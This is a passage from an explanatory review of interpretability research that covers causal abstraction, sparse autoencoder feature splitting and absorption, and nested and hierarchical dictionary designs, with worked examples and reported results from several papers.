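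To test this, one can run the network on a source input that starts with 1, 0, record the values of the first two hidden neurons, and copy them into a run on the base input (1, 1, 0, 1). In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. In the algorithm, the swap changes B₁ from "match" to "no match". Both pairs now count as "no match", so the network should answer yes. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

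An abstraction can also hold approximately. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example that amounts to adding whole numbers while keeping only the tens. For 17 + 25, this description predicts 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. The description is off by 10 whenever the last digits add to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. Other researchers use the largest error instead, which is 10 here.

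In trained networks, a variable is rarely represented by its own separate group of neurons. When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, they could not find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂, but they found both variables after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same vectors in new coordinates. Causal abstraction therefore allows an invertible change of coordinates before grouping the neurons, and researchers have to decide which changes to allow.

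### When any algorithm fits any network

Even a small change of coordinates can be questionable. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the same task with two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Changing D₁ therefore has no effect on the output. Comparing D₁ with D₂ reveals whether the second pair matches, so we can rename D₁ as B₁ and replace D₂ with B₂, which records whether the second pair matches, without losing information. In these coordinates, the circuit computes B₁ and B₂ separately and then compares them. But setting B₁ to a new value in the original circuit requires rewriting how D₂ works, so it is debatable whether the circuit follows the two-step algorithm.

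*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves that task, if there are no limits on the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The theorem covers interchange interventions. It assumes that the inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer preserves all information about the input. It also assumes that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

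Roughly, the construction relies on each input producing its own pattern of activations. A complicated enough map can identify the input from this pattern and label the pattern with the values that the algorithm's variables would have. When an interchange intervention combines labels from different inputs, the map can assign the new combination a pattern that makes the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, and a perfect match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

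Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps. On the task with two pairs, linear maps (in this case, rotations and reflections) matched the two-step algorithm less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores its variables. Non-linear maps, however, matched it almost perfectly in every layer. They even reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

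They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialized models of every size. The model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

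One reply is that these maps overfit. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data. When they tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Accuracy also stayed near 50% with every type of map for a third algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first input into an internal variable, apparently because the non-linear maps were too small. But the maps that fitted random networks also worked on ordinary test data, so checking a map on new inputs is useful only if they differ enough from the inputs used to fit it.

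In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a specified class of maps, such as rotations. The theorem does not apply if that class contains only linear maps, but this restriction assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, although some variables in small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite strong evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. If so, a search limited to linear maps will miss some of the variables that a network uses. The accuracy of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the network's own, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

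A third option is to penalize complicated maps. Researchers tried this with probes but never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty here and recommend deciding case by case.

The objection also applies to coarse-grained explanations. If the summary variables can be any function of the network's state, we can choose the observable itself as the summary and get zero error without explaining anything. Allowing only simple functions rules out most such cases. Another check is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer map fails this check because it fits the random network about as well as the trained one, whereas the linear map fits only the trained network well.

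## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

Training SAEs of different sizes on the same activations produces a series of descriptions from coarse to fine, without a theory of scale. If this series behaves like a change of resolution, each latent of a small dictionary should summarize a specific group of latents in a larger one. Separately trained dictionaries should also agree on those groups.

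### One latent becomes three

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fired on every token of base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as ordinary text characters. The middle dictionary had three base64 latents, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

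Of the three latents, one fires mainly on letters and one on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token of digits is never followed by another. The third latent was harder to identify. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained encoded English-style text and those of the other two did not, a difference nobody had thought to look for.

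Features also split according to what the model predicts. A latent in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The largest dictionary has a version of this latent for machine learning prose, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of features. Related features lie close together in activation space, so a small dictionary covers each cluster with one latent. On this view, a small dictionary is a valid summary of a large one, and choosing the right size matters less than one might think. But they also found that the refinement was "more complex than a tree", because latents merged as well as split as the dictionary grew. This differs from Kadanoff's grouping of the spins in a magnet, where each spin belonged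 to exactly one block.

### Why a general latent stops firing

The sparsity penalty creates a second problem for this view. Let a and d be directions of length one, at right angles, for "animal" and "dog". A text about a cat has the activation h = a, and a text about a dog has h = a + d, because every dog is an animal. A dictionary with the columns a and d needs one active latent for the cat and two for the dog. Now replace the second column with a + d and let the first latent switch off whenever d is present:

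z₁ = ReLU((a − d)·h), z₂ = ReLU(d·h), ĥ = z₁a + z₂(a + d)

For the cat, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives ĥ = a. For the dog, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, which gives ĥ = a + d. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the dog now needs only one active latent. The first latent still looks like an animal detector, but it no longer fires on dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that the loss rewards it. They let a parameter δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (the dictionary above). The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the average sparsity penalty from the two latents is

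p(dog) × (2 − δ) + p(other animal)

The penalty falls steadily as δ grows. If 5% of inputs concern dogs and 20% concern other animals, full absorption lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the column a + d to be longer than one. If an SAE instead fixes every column at length one, z₂ has to be 1.41 for a dog, and full absorption lowers the penalty only to 0.27.

Chanin and colleagues tested this by training an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could fire only together with a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, as the calculation predicts. If the general feature's strength varied, its latent sometimes still fired weakly in those cases, which they call partial absorption.

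A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, and each can create another exception. The general latent may then mean "animal, except dogs, horses and sheep", and the exceptions depend on which specific latents the dictionary contains. The reconstruction ĥ still includes the animal direction for every dog, but someone who reads only the list of active latents will miss it.

### The word "short"

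To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general property with known correct answers, and chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations at the word itself. They used a linear probe for each letter as the standard. They then picked the latent that best matched each probe from SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, but no SAE did as well as the probes.

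One latent in layer 3 (counting from 0) looked like a good detector for words that start with S. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms fired instead. Its direction had about a fifth of the first latent's similarity to the S probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

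Setting this second latent to zero damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other latent did. After the team removed the part of the latent that pointed along the S probe, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the information that the word starts with S.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on two other models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to a later word position. The experiments cover only spelling, but the calculation applies wherever one feature implies another. A latent that seems to detect deception could fail in the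 same way on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

Some splits do no such harm. In one SAE, the detector for words starting with L split into two latents, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Someone who needs the general detector can use both.

### New latents, refinements and compounds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied what the additional latents in a larger dictionary do by moving latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent from the larger SAE lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, it contributes information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already captured that information, and they call it a reconstruction latent. They use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE, since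 adding it would count the same information twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The larger dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents compared with the smaller dictionary of 768, and the other 879 were reconstruction latents. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap in error between the two SAEs. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary had no similar latent.

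The exact numbers depend on the threshold, which the team set at 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after looking at the data. Still, many latents in the larger dictionary did not come from splitting latents in the smaller one. In this respect, a small dictionary leaves out some features rather than representing all of them less precisely.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they are compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine compounds once the dictionary has room for them, although they add no information.

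Leask and colleagues tested this idea by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had to rebuild each column from an average of four of its own 2,304 entries. A latent for Einstein decomposed into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system decomposed into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The entries also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

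This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are partly compounds, but weaker evidence that they are entirely compounds, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the columns. The other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The second SAE also has its own kind of sparsity penalty, a limit on active entries, so we have no more reason to consider its entries basic units than we do the latents they came from.

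The results show no obvious best size for the dictionary, because a small one misses features and a large one combines them. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. When they used a single latent to classify texts in eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied by dataset.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

A hierarchy that belongs to the network should reappear when someone retrains the SAE from a different random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model, the data and the data order the same. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder columns. They called a latent "shared" if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

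Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize agreement between runs and that the right design can achieve it. They pair only the decoder columns and report the average similarity of all pairs. The studies also differ in the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries instead of using the standard SAE's sparsity penalty.

| Study | What the SAE was trained on | Measure | Result |
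|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | share of latents with a similar latent in an SAE of the same size | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, about 32,000 latents | share of latents that match in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | share of latents that match in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | language model activations, TopK | average similarity of paired columns | 0.80 |
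| Song and colleagues | artificial data, TopK | average similarity to the true features | 0.97 |
| Song and colleagues | artificial data, standard SAE | average similarity to the true features | 0.63 |

The 0.80 is an average similarity and the 42% is the share of latents that count as shared, so both can be true. An average of 0.80 is compatible with any share from a third upwards. The share is a third if those latents match perfectly and the rest have a similarity just below the 0.7 threshold, and 100% if every latent has a similarity of 0.80. It could be lower than a third because Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match.

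The two papers disagree about SAE design. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK did much better on artificial data. But their test had only 16 true features in 8 dimensions, and the SAE had exactly 16 latents and the correct number of active entries, numbers that nobody knows for a language model.

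Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. If two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents, and neither can produce the same output from two different sparse codes, the theorem says they are identical apart from the order and length of their columns. This requires the data to contain a certain set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of latents and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For their artificial data, which had 50,000 examples, the required number is 940,800. For 32,768 latents with 32 active, it has 220 digits. The theorem shows that sparsity can in principle determine a dictionary, but it gives no guarantee for SAEs of realistic size.

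Dictionary size probably explains much of the gap between 94% and 30%. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs fell as they added latents and rose with longer training. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore probably misses features that another would find. The drop in agreement as dictionaries grow is evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary approaches an idealized list, since agreement should then rise.

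Finding the same latents in two SAEs would not prove that the latents are real either. The loss favors absorption in every run, so both SAEs can learn an animal detector that doesn't activate on dogs.

### Tiling a circle

The features so far have been single directions, either present or absent, but some may be continuous. The activations for the days of the week, for example, seem to lie around a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen. Each latent covered a short arc, and adding latents made the arcs shorter. An interpreter would see this as feature splitting, although the circle is a single feature with no preferred way to divide it.

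This could also keep a large dictionary from finding rare features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a decision about how many latents nᵢ to give each feature, so as to minimize

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ is the loss on it. If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each, and a dictionary of N latents finds the N most common features. A continuous feature can keep using more. If it occurs a thousand times as often as a rare feature, the next latent goes to it even when the improvement per occurrence is only slightly more than a thousandth as large.

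If pᵢ falls as i^−(1+α) and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, with β smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, making the dictionary ten times larger yields 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary with 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α and β for a language model. One of their tests suggests that they may not. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, extra latents stopped improving the SAEs early on, and the SAEs did not tile the shape.

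Tiling also explains splitting better than it explains disagreement between runs. If two SAEs each cover the circle with four evenly spaced latents, their arcs can be offset by at most 45 degrees, so each latent still has a similarity of at least 0.71 with its closest match, which passes the threshold. More complicated shapes that curve through many dimensions might produce mismatches.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

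All these accounts assume that latents correspond at least roughly to features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this assumption on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, about eight of them active at a time in the simplest setting. Some features could fire only when a parent feature did, as "dog" does with "animal". Plascencia planned to vary the share of these parent-child pairs, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size, and to map where an SAE recovers the features and where it merges them.

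None of 200 training runs produced full recovery or a merge. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, with an error of roughly 0.1% of the input's squared length or less. Yet the best match for a typical feature had a similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73. Recovery required 0.95, and a random dictionary of 256 latents would reach about 0.34. Features matched in only 215 of 51,200 possible cases. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 runs, which used a more usual training method and covered every planned setting, also produced no full recovery and no merge.

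The result shows that low reconstruction error is not evidence that an SAE has found the true features. We can conclude less from it about the SAEs that researchers use in practice. In Plascencia's SAEs, between 23% and 48% of the latents were active on a typical input, 10 to 28 times the true density. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the share of active latents was below 5% for the smallest and 0.04% for the largest. Plascencia also tested only standard SAEs on a single set of artificial features. TopK SAEs, which cannot produce such dense codes, have not yet been tested this way.

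## Do nested dictionaries form a hierarchy of scales?

Separately trained SAEs of different sizes do not form a clean series from coarse to fine, so several groups since 2025 have tried to build that order into training. Their simplest design places the small dictionary inside the large one.

### One dictionary inside another

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a single SAE whose latents have a fixed order. They named it after Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the dictionary had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole dictionary. Each of these initial stretches is a prefix. The loss adds up the errors of all five:

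L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (A small extra term prevents latents from becoming permanently inactive.) BatchTopK enforces sparsity by keeping only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so that the average number of active latents per input equals a chosen value.

This loss penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, with directions a for "animal" and d for "dog", the animal latent could stop firing on dogs because the dog latent took over its direction. Suppose the small prefix contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent fires on a dog, the small prefix reconstructs a and misses d, giving a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, the small prefix reconstructs nothing, and the squared error is 2. With dogs in 5% of inputs, absorption raises the average reconstruction loss by 0.05. It reduces a sparsity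 penalty of weight λ by at most 0.05λ, so it can now lower the total loss only if λ is above 1.

The protection works only when a prefix boundary separates the two latents. If both enter the dictionary in the same group, every term of the loss contains either both of them or neither, so, as before, the loss does not penalize absorption.

Nesting also changes the general latent. If other animals appear in 20% of inputs, and we ignore sparsity, the loss is lowest when the animal latent's column tilts about 7 degrees towards d. The small prefix then recovers a little of the d component of each dog input, but the full dictionary makes a small error on every other animal. The animal latent's meaning therefore depends slightly on how common dogs are in the data.

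### Gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with a known tree of features. It recovered the tree, while an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing whenever a child latent fired. They found the same contrast in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, but in an ordinary SAE with 1,000, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one without these gaps.

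Their largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents. On the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues used to find absorption, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE without nesting. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. On 35 classification tasks, such as recognizing a text's language or a person's profession, the best single latent of the Matryoshka SAE also did better at every sparsity level. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE improved or held steady on most other measures, whereas other designs often got worse.

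Compounds became rarer but did not disappear. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the nested SAE's decoder columns, and it explained 42% of the columns' variance, compared with 55% when they did the same for the BatchTopK SAE.

The drawbacks of nesting were modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance of the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. On small models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know the true features of the board, nesting had no clear advantage, and it did somewhat worse when many latents were active. Most evidence on absorption in real language models still comes from spelling tasks.

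### Subtracting, gating and linking

A Matryoshka SAE orders groups of latents but does not record which specific latent belongs under which general one. Later designs try to capture these relations more directly.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, start from evidence that parent and child concepts tend to lie at right angles, while siblings may overlap. They replace the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in steps. It finds the latent whose column best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and then looks for the best match to what is left, the residual r. If the chosen column D has length one, a step changes the squared error to

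‖r′‖² = ‖r‖² − (D · r)²

so another step can never make the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs lack this property, and their error can rise when someone allows more active latents than they had in training.

In an artificial tree of 20 concepts, matching pursuit recovered the levels and the similarity between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too alike. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels but distorted the relations between siblings. With the same number of active latents, matching pursuit also reconstructed the activations of four vision models better.

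Better reconstruction has not meant less absorption, however. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that matching pursuit did significantly worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting in GPT-2 Small. The animal example suggests a reason. Suppose the dictionary contains a column halfway between a and d. A dog matches this column with strength 1.41, but a or d with strength only 1. The encoder therefore picks the halfway column, which leaves no residual, and the animal latent does not activate.

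Cao and colleagues' own design assigns each latent at most one parent and switches the latent off whenever its parent is off. A child that fires only when its parent does has perfect coverage. Cao and colleagues show that this is not sufficient evidence of a parent-child relation, though researchers had often treated it as such. One of their latents fired on 20% of all tokens without any clear meaning, so it covered most of the others. Another fired on time words such as "today" and "morning", but it also covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those two words.

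They therefore add a second condition, that the child's and the parent's columns both point along the direction a linear probe estimates for the child's concept. To encourage this, the Tree SAE's loss trains each level to improve the reconstruction from the levels above, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training also moves latents that never fire to parents that seem to need more children. Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, reconstructed the activations better, and contained far more pairs that met both conditions. However, their rigid structure left them with many latents that never fire.

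A tree is too restrictive if a concept has several parents. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a latent from Gemma 2 2B for references to the appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents fire on appeals to a higher court, on forms of the word "appeal", and on parties to litigation. All three were active in 442 of the child's 484 activations. The child was active in 99% of the cases where all three parents were active, but in at most 38% of the cases where a given parent was.

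Their adaptive graph SAE compares complete sets of parents for each latent (the child), including the empty set. A set must cover the child's activations and approximate its contribution, and the child must still improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide. The resulting graph guides further training, which moves content absorbed by a child back to its parents. On artificial data in which eight features had no parent, eight had one and eight had two, the method recovered all 24 parent sets.

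Shen and colleagues tested the links in each design's graph on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. A link passed if it predicted new activations, the child added something beyond its parents, and a language model rated the link sensible without being told which design it came from.

| Design | Variance explained | Absorption | Links that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph SAE | 67.0% | 9.2% | 70% |
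| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 66.8% | 51.4% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added afterwards | 68.0% | 12.7% | 25% |
| Another design with one parent per latent | 66.5% | 10.2% | 51% |
| Tree SAE | 66.3% | 5.1% | 19% |

The Tree SAE's absorption is low partly because it has fewer active latents. Its score on links is harder to explain, because Cao and colleagues had found it better than Matryoshka SAEs in this respect. The two teams used different models and tests, and each scored the designs partly on conditions that its own design optimizes. A language model's judgement is a more independent test. By that test alone, about 75% of the adaptive graph SAE's links were sensible, compared with 58% to 69% of the ordinary SAE's.

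Even in the adaptive graph SAE, 65% of the active latents had neither a parent nor a child, so most active latents were not part of any hierarchy.

### What should a concept hierarchy satisfy?

Such disagreements are hard to settle without shared criteria. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) draw on older research on taxonomies to propose seven requirements for a meaningful concept hierarchy, along with a way to measure each without human labels.

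| Requirement | What the metric measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another |
| Hierarchical abstractness | how often a child's images are more alike than its parent's |
| Sibling similarity | how closely the typical images of a parent's children resemble one another |
| Activation implication | how often the parent is active when the child is |
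| Activation dominance | how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | how often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child |

As a check, they applied the metrics for interpretability, abstractness and sibling similarity to ImageNet, an image dataset with a human-made hierarchy. The child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of parent-child pairs.

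They then tested six SAE designs on three models: CLIP (trained on images and captions), DINOv2 (trained on images alone), and the image representations inside Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts pictures. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time. Most designs do not output a hierarchy, so Grandien and colleagues linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength. This rule guarantees a high score on activation implication. It also hides some of the absorption, because a parent that is inactive on many of its child's inputs is never linked to that child.

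An ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP already gave a reasonable hierarchy of meanings. About a third of its latents entered the graph, with strong scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. But the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent, and an active parent rarely had an active child.

Bussmann and colleagues' design did better on most measures of joint activity, but its latents were mostly abstract, and its child latents were not more specific than their parents beyond what chance would predict. The best overall results came from a different kind of Matryoshka SAE, which nests the number of active latents rather than the dictionary. It has to reconstruct the input from its 64 strongest activations, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. Its graph on CLIP contained 3,341 latents, 1,147 of them at the third level or deeper. No other design had more than about 80 at those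 levels. Part of this depth may be repetition, since around 1,700 of its latents were active on largely the same images as a sibling.

Imposing a hierarchy did not work better. One design gives each of 361 parents exactly 16 children, which ensures that they fire together. But the children often had no recognizable meaning, and the parents were usually more specific than the children. Matching pursuit produced no graph on CLIP. When Grandien and colleagues used another similarity measure to build one, the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of pairs.

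The most important finding concerns soft absorption, a milder form in which the general latent stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues use the term "hard absorption" for the form that Chanin and colleagues described, in which the general latent switches off.

Suppose "dog" varies in strength, so that the activation is a + s d, and the dog latent's column is d + 0.5a. The reconstruction is then perfect if the dog latent fires at strength s and the animal latent at 1 − 0.5s. The animal latent has strength 0.8 at s = 0.4, but only 0.2 at s = 1.6, when the dog is very clear. It is active in both cases, so activation implication is perfect, yet it weakens as the dog becomes more obvious, and the correlation between parent and child is −1.

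In real SAEs, the average correlation was above zero, but every design had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation. Nesting reduced hard absorption but did not remove soft absorption. Anyone who reads a latent's strength as the amount of a concept will therefore sometimes get the order wrong. Grandien and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept less sparse codes to get consistent hierarchies.

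A hierarchy can also reflect the network's training rather than the objects in the pictures. On CLIP, one latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, presumably because their captions share a word. This grouping may describe CLIP correctly even though it classifies the objects poorly. The tests used only images, so they do not show how well the same designs organize a language model's concepts.

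### Dictionary size as a renormalization scale

One could treat the length of a prefix as a scale and each shorter prefix as a renormalization step. In the chain of magnets, coarse-graining does more than shorten a list because it has three properties: small steps combine into large ones, the remaining spins keep their correlations, and the new couplings include the effects of the removed spins. Nested dictionaries can be compared with the chain on each property.

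In a one-dimensional Ising chain with coupling K, removing every second spin twice turns tanh K into (tanh K)⁴, as does removing three of every four spins at once. Similarly, cutting a nested dictionary of 65,536 latents to its first 30,720 and then to its first 14,336 leaves the same latents as cutting straight to 14,336. But any list in a fixed order has this property, because each cut only deletes items and leaves the rest unchanged.

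A harder test would be to check whether training finds the same small prefix with and without the intermediate sizes in the loss. Bussmann and colleagues did not compare latents this way, but they trained SAEs with three, five and ten nested sizes. Compared with five sizes, three gave better next-token loss but worse absorption. Ten gave slightly better absorption but much worse next-token loss and interpretability. The number of sizes therefore seems to matter, though the smallest prefix also differed in size between these SAEs. A test of this would also have to account for differences between training runs with identical settings.

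Links between latents do not combine reliably either. Suppose latent B fires 1,000 times and its parent A is active in 900 of them. Latent C fires 100 times, 90 of them together with B. Both links reach the 90% threshold that Grandien and colleagues use. But those 90 cases may all be among the 100 where B fires and A is inactive, so A and C may never fire together. A path of several links therefore doesn't guarantee that the top latent is informative about the bottom one.

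The Matryoshka loss trains each prefix to preserve only the activations. Bussmann and colleagues also measured the next-token loss of Gemma 2 2B when they fed the reconstructions back into the model. With the full dictionary and enough active latents, the loss was about as good as with other SAEs. They then compared prefixes of 2,304 to 36,864 latents with separately trained SAEs of the same sizes and sparsity. The separately trained SAEs explained more variance and gave a lower next-token loss, by a larger margin at small sizes. Researchers have thus measured next-token prediction as an observable along the series of prefixes, but it does not stay fixed. The results on probing and absorption come from full dictionaries, so we cannot infer from them what the small prefixes preserve.

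One can also choose the coarse latents by their effect on the observable. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) estimate each latent's effect on the next-token loss, for latents in the smallest prefix, by multiplying its activation by the slope of the loss along its column. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect, retrain the SAE around it, and repeat. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents were in both of the last two selections, and SAEs trained around them improved on several standard benchmarks.

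This comes closer to Greenspan and colleagues' idea that relevance depends on the observable. But a latent's score is the 99th percentile of its estimated effect across token positions, so a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of positions scores zero, no matter how large its effect is there.

The influence of omitted latents is the least understood of the three. In the chain of magnets, the new coupling K′ contains the full effect of the removed spins on the remaining ones. In the animal example, the general latent's 7-degree lean similarly corrects for the missing dog latent, but only on average. In muon decay, the error was small because the muon's mass is tiny compared with the W's. Nested dictionaries have no such small ratio. If an SAE explains 70% of the variance, the length of the part it leaves out is typically about √0.3, or 55%, of the activation's distance from the mean. A later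 layer could respond mainly to that part.

Costa and colleagues prove that another step cannot worsen the reconstruction, and Cao and colleagues prove that their training aligns parents with the concepts of their children. Neither proof bounds how much reconstruction error can change behaviour. Such a bound would also require a number L such that changing the activation by some distance changes the observable by at most L times that distance. Bussmann and colleagues' measurements of next-token loss give the average effect of replacing the activations, but a bound would have to cover the largest effect, including on inputs nobody has tried.

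## What have higher-level measurements found in trained language models?

Researchers who use dictionaries start from a list of latents and look for order in it. Others measure a trained network without building a dictionary, as a physicist can measure the heat capacity of a solid without listing its atoms. They may disturb the network's weights and record how its errors change, or look for a predicted structure in its activations. All these methods average over something, so they can't detect anything that cancels in the average.

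### How many directions matter?

Many weights in a large network can change a little without changing what the network does. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with models that have this kind of slack. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

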